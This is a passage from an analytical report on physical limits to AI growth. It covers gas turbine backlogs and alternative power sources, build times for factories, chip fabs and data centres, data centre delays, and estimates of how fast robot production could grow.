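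Some of this delay is voluntary. A developer who still has to find a site, a gas pipeline and a construction company has no use for a turbine in 2028. Strazik says GE Vernova does not book a firm order until the customer has a credible schedule for these things, and that some customers are trying to secure builders for the early 2030s. Making turbines faster would not get these customers' power plants finished any sooner, because construction determines the completion date.

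Germany's Siemens Energy also has a full order book. It sold 194 gas turbines in its 2025 financial year, up from 100 the year before (Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary*, 2026). By the end of March 2026 it had firm orders for about 60 GW and expected 90 to 100 GW, including reservations, by the end of September. S&P Global reports that the company had no free capacity until its 2028 financial year and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. In the following quarter, its orders across all businesses were 1.57 times its revenue, according to tED magazine, so the total backlog was still growing.

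Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan is the third large supplier. In 2025 its chief executive, Eisaku Ito, said the company would aim to double its turbine output within two years. Buyers are also turning to newer suppliers. According to a ServerNews headline from autumn 2026, Doosan overtook Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the United States.

### Reservations and paying for priority

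A reservation lets a developer get in line before the project is ready. The developer pays the manufacturer early and usually loses the money if it pulls out, so projects are less likely to drop out of the turbine queue than the interconnection queue, where most do. But 63 of GE Vernova's 116 GW were only reservations in July. If half of them lapsed, about 85 GW would remain, and at the planned rates the company would finish these in early 2030, a year sooner than if none lapsed.

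Siemens Energy tries to turn reservations into orders within six to 12 months on average. GE Vernova expected its firm orders to exceed its reservations by the end of 2026. Customers who convert their reservations pay more than earlier buyers did. GE Vernova's orders from the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those from late 2025, and ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Part of this increase comes from a larger share of small turbines and extra equipment, so the price of a given machine has risen less.

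Companies that build AI data centres can afford such prices. In early 2025 John Ketchum, then chief executive of the utility NextEra, put the cost of a new gas plant at $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022. At that price a one-gigawatt plant costs $2.4 billion, while an AI data centre that uses a gigawatt costs about $40 billion, mostly for computer chips. Paying 50% more for the power plant would add only 3% to the total cost, and starting a year earlier could bring in several billion dollars of revenue. For a utility, the same premium directly raises the cost of electricity, and a regulator may refuse to let the utility pass the increase on to customers.

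A wealthy buyer can offer the manufacturer a premium, take over another developer's reservation or buy a project that already has turbines on order. The average wait is therefore a poor guide to how long the richest buyer has to wait. Published backlogs do not show which buyers moved ahead of others, but data centres account for only about 20% of the capacity in GE Vernova's order book, so they have not displaced utilities.

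GE Vernova can make 20 GW of gas turbines a year, which is 1.5% of American generating capacity. Doubling the country's electricity supply in a few years would require far more turbines than anyone is making.

### Smaller machines and other substitutes

Developers who cannot wait for a large turbine have several alternatives. Most cost more per unit of electricity, but are available years earlier.

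| Option | Approximate time | Approximate cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine plant, new order | Delivery in 2031, operation in 2032–33 | $2,400 per kW (2025) | The wait |
| Small turbine based on a jet engine | About two years to first delivery for some new models | $1,000 per kW for the turbine alone | Burns more gas |
| Gas engines | One and a half to two years | $2,000 per kW | Many machines to maintain |
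| Fuel cells | A few months | $3,000 per kW | Parts wear out and need replacing |
| Solar panels and batteries with gas backup | About two years | $93–109 per MWh | Needs a lot of land |

These figures date from 2023 to early 2026, and rising demand has probably made some of them too optimistic.

Aeroderivative turbines are based on aircraft engines. They typically produce 30 to 50 MW, compared with several hundred for a large turbine, and often arrive nearly ready to run. Strazik says that commissioning one may take six months instead of 18, and that some customers use them for interim power. If the small turbine ships two years before the large one and takes a year less to commission, its owner has power three years earlier. But the queue for aeroderivatives is growing too. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 and shipped 16. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports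 that Baker Hughes, which sells smaller turbines, had record orders in the same period.

Other companies have entered this market. ProEnergy in Missouri rebuilds used Boeing 747 engines into 48 MW generators, and by late 2025 it had sold 21 for two data centre projects. Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing a passenger jet, took a $1.25 billion order in December 2025 for 29 turbines of 42 MW each, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Boom had never sold a power turbine, so that date is much less certain than one from GE Vernova.

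A few companies have rented trailer-mounted turbines. xAI, now SpaceXAI, used them in 2024 to start its first large data centre in Memphis within months. The turbines' emissions led to complaints from residents and a dispute over permits. By autumn 2026 the company faced a new lawsuit over its turbines in Mississippi.

Gas engines work like very large truck engines and come in units of a few megawatts up to about 20. Because many factories make engines for ships and industry, buyers can draw on more manufacturing capacity than for gas turbines. In 2025 the Finnish company Wärtsilä took an order for 282 MW of engines for an American data centre, with delivery in 2027. The operator has to maintain many machines, but when one breaks down the others keep running.

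Fuel cells generate electricity from gas by a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Bloom Energy builds them in small, identical units. In July 2025 it promised the software company Oracle that it would power an entire data centre within 90 days. In January 2026 a subsidiary of the utility AEP agreed to pay $2.65 billion for a large part of an option on 900 MW of fuel cells, or at least $2,900 per kilowatt. GE Vernova is also developing fuel cells, but in mid-2026 it was still testing how long they last and did not expect commercial talks before 2027.

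Batteries arrive quickly because factories mass-produce them and keep them in stock. In 2017 Tesla finished a 100 MW battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the contract. But batteries need another power source to charge them. Running a 100 MW data centre for a day on batteries alone takes 2,400 megawatt-hours of storage, which costs about $480 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW gas plant costs about $240 million and can run for as long as it has fuel.

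Solar panels can charge the batteries. *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough*, a 2024 study of off-grid power for AI data centres by Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, found that a system that gets 44% of its energy from the sun, with batteries and gas generators for the rest, would cost $93 per megawatt-hour, against $86 for large gas turbines alone. A 90% solar system would cost $109. The study estimated that a developer could build such a system in about two years. Since electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, a few dollars more per megawatt-hour matter less than several years of delay. But a data centre that uses a gigawatt around the clock would need tens of square kilometres of panels, which rules out most sites near cities.

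These options weaken the claim that turbine backlogs will hold AI companies back for five years or more. A developer with money can probably combine them to get a few hundred megawatts within one or two years. They are less useful to a utility with millions of customers, who would notice the higher cost. A much larger buyer would soon exhaust the supply of engines, small turbines and fuel cells too.

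### Why manufacturers expand slowly

With several years of orders in hand and prices rising, transformer makers have announced many new factories. Power Magazine counts nearly $2 billion of commitments in North America since 2023. The sums are modest compared with the power plants, worth billions, that the industry is delaying. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in Virginia that should become the country's largest for big transformers by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production at a $150 million plant in North Carolina in early 2027. Virginia Transformer expects to raise output at its Georgia site by 70% for $40 million.

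Manufacturers started expanding late because margins had long been low and demand had been flat for years. Training also slows expansion, since new workers need long practice before they can wind a large coil alone. Tariffs of up to 50% on copper, and others on steel, make American transformers more expensive to produce, while tariffs on imported transformers protect the same factories from foreign competition. A company making a 30-year investment cannot know which of these tariffs will last. Cleveland-Cliffs announced a $150 million transformer factory in West Virginia in 2024 and dropped the plan in 2025.

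Turbine makers have a more specific reason for caution. American developers rushed to build gas plants around 2000, and in 2002 they completed more than 50 GW, several times as much as in 1999. Then electricity prices fell, many developers ran into financial trouble and orders collapsed. The industry misjudged demand again in the 2010s. In 2017, Siemens estimated that manufacturers worldwide could build about 400 large gas turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. It announced 6,900 job cuts, and a few weeks later General Electric cut 12,000 jobs in its power business.

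GE Vernova's spending suggests that it does not want to repeat this. In the first half of 2026 it generated about $10 billion in free cash flow, spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October it doubled its share buyback programme to $20 billion and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage components (Phillips). That price is about 20 times the cost of Hitachi's Virginia plant, but the purchase adds no capacity by itself. When an analyst asked in July whether major new capacity was still off the table, Strazik said the company would reach 30 GW by adding machines to its existing buildings and using them better. Customers' down payments will cover the cost.

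Siemens Energy is cautious too. In its 2025 financial year it decided on investments of up to €2 billion, many at existing sites and some for transformers, including €220 million for its Nuremberg factory (Siemens Energy). It expects €4 to €5 billion in free cash flow before tax in 2026 alone. Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Q1 2026 (Media) earnings summary* says the company expects high turbine demand through 2030 and plans its capacity accordingly. A foundry opened in 2029 would have little time to pay for itself if demand fell after 2030.

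Engineering limits also slow expansion. GE Vernova hired and trained workers at its plant in Greenville, South Carolina, about a year before it needed them. By July it had installed 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories and expected to have about 400 by December. It met the schedule it had set in December 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), but it still needs more castings and forgings before it can expand further. Its suppliers must also decide whether to expand, and jet engine makers compete for the same castings.

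The boom around 2000 is the best evidence that, over several years, manufacturers' caution limits turbine output more than engineering does. Manufacturers multiplied their deliveries in three or four years then, whereas GE Vernova now plans to raise its output by half in four years. Today's blades are harder to cast, so the industry might not match that earlier pace, but the planned increase looks well below what it could do if someone else carried the risk. Strazik gives a different reason for the plan. He says supply and demand for large turbines will be roughly balanced over the next five to six years. Building much more than that would lower the price of every turbine the company sells.

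A government or a very rich company could remove much of the risk by guaranteeing to buy the output of new factories for 10 or 15 years. AI systems might help to design the factories and coordinate suppliers, but the guarantee would not require any AI. The guarantee would not help today's customers much. If GE Vernova received one and managed to make 60 GW of turbines in 2029 instead of 27 GW, it would finish its 116 GW order book in January 2030 instead of February 2031. That is only 13 months sooner, because the company would already have built nearly half of the turbines when the new capacity arrived. Later buyers would gain more, since each further 60 GW of orders would add one year to the wait instead of two.

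## Building and starting up factories, chip plants and data centres

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai built its first trial cars eight to nine months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries a similar factory takes at least two years. Chip plants take even longer, because they need thousands of delicate machines and a long period of adjustment. A company that already has a power supply can build a data centre in about a year.

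### From an empty site to full production

A company first looks for land with enough electricity, water, roads and workers nearby. It applies for building and environmental permits while its engineers design the plant. Crews then level the ground, pour the foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof, which form the shell. Electricians and pipefitters install utilities such as power, water, ventilation and compressed air. The production machines, which the industry calls tools, go in next. During commissioning, engineers test each machine alone and then the whole line, before production ramps up.

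Many of these steps overlap. Machine makers can build the tools while construction crews put up the building, as long as the company orders early enough. Crews can pour foundations before engineers have finished designing the ventilation. In a car factory, some workers can bolt down presses at one end while others roof the other. But foundations have to come before walls, most machines need a dry building with power, and nobody can test the whole line until the last machine is in place.

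### Ordinary factories

Shanghai's government approved Tesla's plan in July 2018, and the company leased the land in October, according to iiab.live's *Gigafactory Shanghai*. A public consultation on the factory's environmental impact opened that month and was due to last ten working days, according to *Giga Shanghai*. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and announced on October 23 that it was building complete cars on a trial basis. The lead time from the city's approval to trial production was about 15 months.

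A shorter figure is better known. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* cites Chinese state media reports that the factory went from permits to grid connection in 168 working days, or "about six months". That conversion implies that crews worked six or seven days a week, since 168 working days would take nearly eight months at five days a week.

Trial production was also a long way from full output. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted 1,000 cars a week by the end of 2019, while the factory's first phase was meant to produce 250,000 a year (China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production*), or nearly 5,000 a week.

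Tesla later built a second factory in Shanghai, for large grid batteries, in nine months, from groundbreaking in May 2024 to the start of production in February 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025)). Tesla had announced the project in April 2023 (Chen, *Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory goes from groundbreaking to production in 9 months*). The lead time from announcement to production was 22 months, and construction took less than half of it.

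The best recent estimates for factories in general come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine months at best if demand is huge and cost is not a constraint. They expect two years or more in most Western countries. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the projects.

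Refitting an existing car factory in the United States takes six to ten months. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. A refit saves time because the building, the grid connection and much of the workforce are already there, so most of the work is replacing the machines. For a Western company, this is probably the fastest way to get a large factory. The advantage is smaller in China, where a new building takes about as long as a refit. The owner also loses the old line's output, and the number of car factories available to convert is limited.

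### Why Western plants take longer

The most detailed comparison between countries covers chip plants. It comes from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 of them. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives these typical times:

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
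| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

An American plant takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those months come before construction, during permitting and design, and the other 11 come during construction. If American permits and design took no longer than Taiwanese ones, the American plant would still need 30 months.

Working hours could explain much of the difference in construction time between Taiwan and the United States. Taiwanese crews build around the clock, and American crews generally don't. Working three shifts a day instead of one could in theory cut construction time to a third, and Taiwanese projects actually take a little over half as long as American ones. But longer hours probably don't explain the whole difference, because night work is less productive and some steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden,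 take the same time however many shifts crews work.

Labour is another constraint. Building a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Semiconductor Digest. At 35 million hours, finishing in 24 months would take about 8,600 full-time workers on average, and finishing in 13 months would take nearly 16,000. For comparison, Denain and Rivière estimate that a Tesla factory takes about 2,000 people to build. Few American regions have thousands of spare pipefitters and electricians. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC struggled to find skilled workers locally when it began building in Arizona (TechSpot).

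Experience also reduces the number of hours. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, says that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details a Western drawing includes, because the builders already know them. Their suppliers are also close by and used to the work. American builders have had less practice, finishing 22 chip plants in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, while China went from 14 to 95 (Tom's Hardware). In the 2010s an American plant took 918 days on average and a Taiwanese one 642. This nine-month gap is close to Exyte's figure of 11 months, although the two comparisons may not cover the same stages.

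The end point of Exyte's figures is also unclear. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts the 19 months in Taiwan up to the handover of the building, while Semiconductor Digest, reporting on a talk by Blaschitz, counts to the first wafers. Handover seems more likely, since installing and adjusting the tools can take another year. Exyte also sells a service that simulates plants before construction, so it has a reason to emphasise delays that better planning could avoid.

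Exyte's split between permits and construction may not apply to a car factory, which is much simpler to build. But the Shanghai case suggests that how quickly permits are granted depends heavily on political will. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly the authorities approved the factory, and took the speed of the land purchase and the state bank loans as a sign of support from Beijing. A Western government could also prioritise a favoured project, but would find it harder to overrule courts and local councils.

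### Chip plants

A chip plant, or fab, prints billions of transistors onto discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That adds up to three to five years for a manufacturing process that already works. In July, Wei said a new process takes five to seven years in total, including its development (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was partly answering questions about competitors, and TSMC, as the market leader, benefits if investors believe there are "no shortcuts", but the company's own projects broadly fit his figures.

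A large fab may have 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, for power, water, gases, chemicals and exhaust. That makes about 100,000 connections, and a leak in one of them can ruin wafers or injure workers. The tools stand in a cleanroom, where filters remove nearly all dust from the air, so workers can't start installing them while others are still cutting concrete nearby. Construction and tool installation therefore overlap less than in a car factory. Before installation starts, the air handling has to be running, and engineers have to confirm that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable (Tom's Hardware).

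TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and production began in the last quarter of 2024, more than four years later. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025. In July 2026, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected TSMC to start moving tools in only in the fourth quarter. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, installation was under way by then and the company expected to start production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, the stages between finishing the building and starting production will take roughly two years.

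TSMC chose to take some of that time. Focus Taiwan reports that the company originally planned to start production at the second fab in 2028, but brought the date forward because American customers asked it to. TSMC could probably have installed the tools earlier if it had wanted the capacity earlier.

TSMC is faster in Taiwan. In October Wei announced another fab in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, the same generation as the second Arizona fab. Production is due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Wei says construction alone takes two to three years, so TSMC had probably prepared the site beforehand. Tainan also already has fabs of the same type, with suppliers, engineers and utilities nearby.

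### Lithography machines and other tools

The most advanced fabs depend on lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it delivered roughly 50 a year between 2023 and 2025. Chipmakers usually order them more than a year ahead. ASML assembles and tests each machine at its factory, takes it apart, ships it in dozens of containers and puts it back together at the fab, which takes months. Most other tools are much quicker to install.

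TSMC's statements on tool supply became more cautious during 2026. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, expected no bottlenecks because the company plans capacity with its suppliers well in advance. In October he described supply as tight. TSMC has raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with a total of $101 billion over the previous three years, and it has nearly 20 plants under construction. If its competitors expand at the same pace, the toolmakers will need new capacity too, and chipmakers could finish cleanrooms before the machines for them arrive.

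A chipmaker can respond faster to a jump in demand by putting up buildings in advance. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a fab that costs more than $20 billion, and having an empty cleanroom ready would save the two years or more that construction takes. The chipmaker would then have to wait only for the tools and for ramp-up. The risk is that demand falls and the building stands empty for years.

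Existing fabs can also be adapted, much like car factories. TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support advanced production. These conversions avoid most of the construction, but they add less capacity than new plants and reduce the supply of older chips.

A new chipmaker has more to learn than an established one, and even a plant that is built quickly needs people who know how to operate it. Musk's Terafab project aims to build a chip plant for his companies. By October, TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using some of the plant's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the plant.

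### Why ramp-up takes so long

An advanced wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Machines add a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away, clean the wafer and start on the next layer. By a common rule of thumb, each printed layer takes one to one and a half days, so 80 layers take 80 to 120 days.

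This cycle time slows learning. If engineers change an early step, they wait about three months to see its effect on the finished chip. If each change depends on the result of the last one, they can make about four a year. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month also has about 60,000 in process at any time, and all of them may share a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

Engineers work around this by trying several settings at once on different wafers, measuring test patterns partway through, and sending urgent wafers to the front of the queue at every machine. Wafers spend a large part of the cycle time waiting for machines, so an urgent batch can finish much sooner, but skipping the queue doesn't shorten the time spent inside the machines.

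What the engineers are trying to raise is the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects land at random, the yield is approximately

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The defect densities below are invented, but the areas are typical of a phone chip and a large AI chip:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
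|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

Reducing defects from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the output of phone chips by about a fifth and the output of AI chips fivefold, from the same number of wafers. In practice the difference is smaller, because AI chip designers include spare circuits and sell chips with a few faulty parts switched off. Even so, an immature fab produces far fewer usable AI chips than its wafer count suggests.

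TSMC started high-volume production of its newest generation of chips, at 2 nanometres, in the fourth quarter of 2025. The chips brought in too little to show up in the revenue breakdown for the first quarter of 2026, then made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC expects its yearly capacity for these chips to more than double in 2027. It starts each new generation in Taiwan because the fabs have to work closely with its researchers there. The Arizona fabs copy a process that already works, so they should need less experimentation, but TrendForce still puts the time from tool installation to qualified production lines at up to a year.

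### Data centres

A data centre is a simpler building than a fab. It needs a floor that can carry heavy racks, a large electricity supply, backup power and cooling. It has almost no ramp-up, since the servers work at full speed once technicians have installed and tested them. The owner can also open one hall while crews are still building the next. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to a press release from the data firm Sightline Climate in Utility Dive (2026).

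xAI holds the best-known record for speed. The company says its first large data centre in Memphis was running 122 days after work started in 2024. It refitted an empty factory building, and its rented turbines meant it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection.

Starting from bare ground is slower. In March 2025 the developer DataOne set out to build the first 50 megawatts of a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated walls and other parts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed the site on satellite images for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer to install. In mid-December crews were still installing chillers for the second half of the building.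 The project took 10 to 11 months, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast.

Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it. SemiAnalysis reports waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas, several times as long as construction takes. Developers therefore buy multiple sites at once and go ahead with whichever gets power first. A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening.

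Few developers avoid the grid completely. Latitude Media reports that more than half of the large data centres due in 2026 planned to use a grid connection, 3% planned to rely only on their own power, and a quarter had not disclosed a power source. But the largest projects often combine grid and on-site power. According to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), sites with some or all of their power on site make up less than a tenth of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

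### Whether half of the planned capacity is late

In February 2026 Sightline estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data centre capacity due that year would open late. It had tracked 777 projects above 50 megawatts announced since the start of 2024. About 140 of them, totalling 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Sightline found 5 gigawatts under construction and no sign of building work for the other 11 gigawatts.

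These figures cover the whole world. An April article by Bloomberg applied Sightline's data to the United States, where about 12 GW was due and 5 GW was under construction. Other outlets then reported delayed projects as cancelled, although Sightline had counted only nine cancellations among all its projects. In July Patrizio reported the same range from a firm named Currence, along with the same 777 projects, 190 GW of announcements and 5 GW under construction. This is almost certainly Sightline's count again, so it does not confirm the original figures.

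The 30% to 50% estimate is extrapolated from 2025. That year, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed, and developers of another 10% moved their opening dates without much notice (OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026)), for a total of 36%. Sightline expected 2026 to be harder, because the projects due in 2025 dated from before the worst shortages of labour and equipment.

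Sightline's count of construction sites implies an even higher figure. If a data centre takes at least 12 months to build and 11 of the 16 GW had not been started by February, nearly 70% should not be finished by the end of the year. Sightline forecast a lower share, which suggests that it expected some developers to build unusually fast or knew its count was incomplete. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the count is far too low. They estimate from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States.

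Sightline measures delays against the date a project's developer announced, while SemiAnalysis measures them against its own forecast, which already assumes that inexperienced developers will miss their dates. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no sign of work on the site and never counted on it. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and has an interest in discrediting cheaper ones, but its assumption about inexperienced developers fits Sightline's finding that delays were most common among small and new developers.

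Both firms could therefore be right. A large share of announced capacity misses its date, and much of it had little chance of meeting it. For AI computing, the delays to well-funded projects matter more. Oracle told investors in June that its campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. The campus was going to run on gas turbines, but state officials doubted that their emissions would stay below the limit the developer had requested. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which are quick to deliver but still need gas. The state had refused in March to let the gas pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route.

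In this case the delay came from permits. In New Jersey it came from suppliers and installation, and at a Core Scientific site in Texas from permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware. Sightline lists the general causes as power, grid equipment and local opposition. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) adds skilled labour and reports that even projects backed by large technology companies are at risk. Nobody seems to have published how many months each cause adds.

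The figures for 2027 are even weaker evidence of delay. In April, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) relayed that developers had announced 21.5 GW for that year and had only 6.3 GW under construction. But construction of a data centre that takes 12 to 18 months to build and is due in December 2027 does not have to start until the second half of 2026.

### The effect on computing power for AI

Data centre capacity is growing quickly despite many delays. A record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, and a Sightline analyst expected 2026 to exceed it (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)). If half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 is delayed to a later year, 8 GW will still open, about a third more than in 2025. If 30% is delayed, about 11 GW will open, nearly double the 2025 total.

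A delay that affects all projects equally lowers computing capacity at any date but does not slow its growth. Suppose capacity doubles every 12 months. If every project then opens six months late, capacity is 2^(−6/12), or 71%, of what it would have been, and it still doubles every 12 months. Growth slows only while delays lengthen. If they lengthen by two months each year, capacity grows at five sixths of its former rate and doubles every 14.4 months. The trend in delays therefore matters more for growth than the share of projects that are late.

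Late data centres reduce computing power less when chips are scarce, because companies can send the chips to sites that are ready. If buildings with power are scarce instead, chips sit in storage and lose value as newer ones appear. TSMC's managers said in January that wafers were the main bottleneck, because the large cloud companies had arranged their power five or six years earlier (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). A chipmaker wants its customers to believe this, since it encourages them to order more. But TSMC is also spending over $60 billion a year on that assumption, and it sent its own teams to check on construction and power at American data centres. In October Wei described the results as good.

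AI companies can get more chips before new fabs open if TSMC makes fewer chips for other products. High-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while phones fell from 26% to 21%. This source of growth will run out, because even if TSMC stopped making everything else, high-performance computing's share could rise only by about half, to 100%.

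After that, supply depends on new fabs, and most of those that will matter before 2029 are already under construction. If AI suddenly became much more valuable in 2027, companies could start building new data centres and open them in 2028 where power was available, but a fab that TSMC decided on at the same time would not reach full output until between 2030 and 2032. Better chip designs and more efficient software could increase useful computing power sooner, because neither needs a new building. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on December 4, 2026 (EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026)). By Wei's figures, a fab started that day will be ready between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

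## Making robots and putting them to work

A shortage of skilled workers slows many construction projects. Robots that could lay pipes, pull cables and run machines around the clock would ease this shortage, but someone has to manufacture them first.

Denain and Rivière, who also estimated how long factories take to build, studied how fast robot production could grow. In their scenario, robots learn to do most manual work within the next few years, so demand is almost unlimited and money is no longer a constraint.

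### Current production

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, and quadrupeds walk on four legs. Robotic arms are the stationary machines that weld, lift and assemble in factories. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
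| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection. Doubling output is much easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable. Quadrupeds already inspect and guard industrial sites, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600.

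Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing in 2026, although nobody knows the exact numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, which is consistent with a doubling time of six months. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

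The mix of buyers has changed less. Entertainment, research, education and data collection still accounted for more than 60% of the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Demand in these markets could be met long before humanoids are good enough for construction sites.

### Production growth after demand shocks

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate how much faster production could grow if robots became very useful. The multipliers below compare each year's output with the previous year's. The last column shows the multiplier during the shock divided by the multiplier before the shock.

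| Case | Before | During | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

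They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical of the most comparable cases. The rubber industry grew faster, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency. The multiplier for drones looks low for an industry that went from small workshops to making more than two million drones a year, so it may cover a broader category.

Output of quadruped robots doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises that factor to 3.2, and a speed-up of 2.2 raises it to 5.1, which shortens the doubling time to between five and seven months.

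For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the demand shock arrives. The same speed-ups would then multiply output by 3.5 to 5.5 each year, bringing it to roughly 10 to 30 million a year after three years. The upper end would require three consecutive years of faster growth than in any of the six wartime cases.

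Robot companies lack the power wartime governments had to order car makers to stop making cars, although demand for a machine that can replace a worker might be stronger than any government's demand for tanks. Robot companies can also have trouble raising money. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the American robot maker Boston Dynamics has shelved its stock market listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

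### Factory space and gearboxes

The American company Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot factory that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and is meant to reach 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, 20 times the size of Tesla's Texas factory. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. If the factory made only 500 robots a year, the most it makes now, the same output would take 1.4 billion square feet, so the estimate depends heavily on a target that Agility has not reached.

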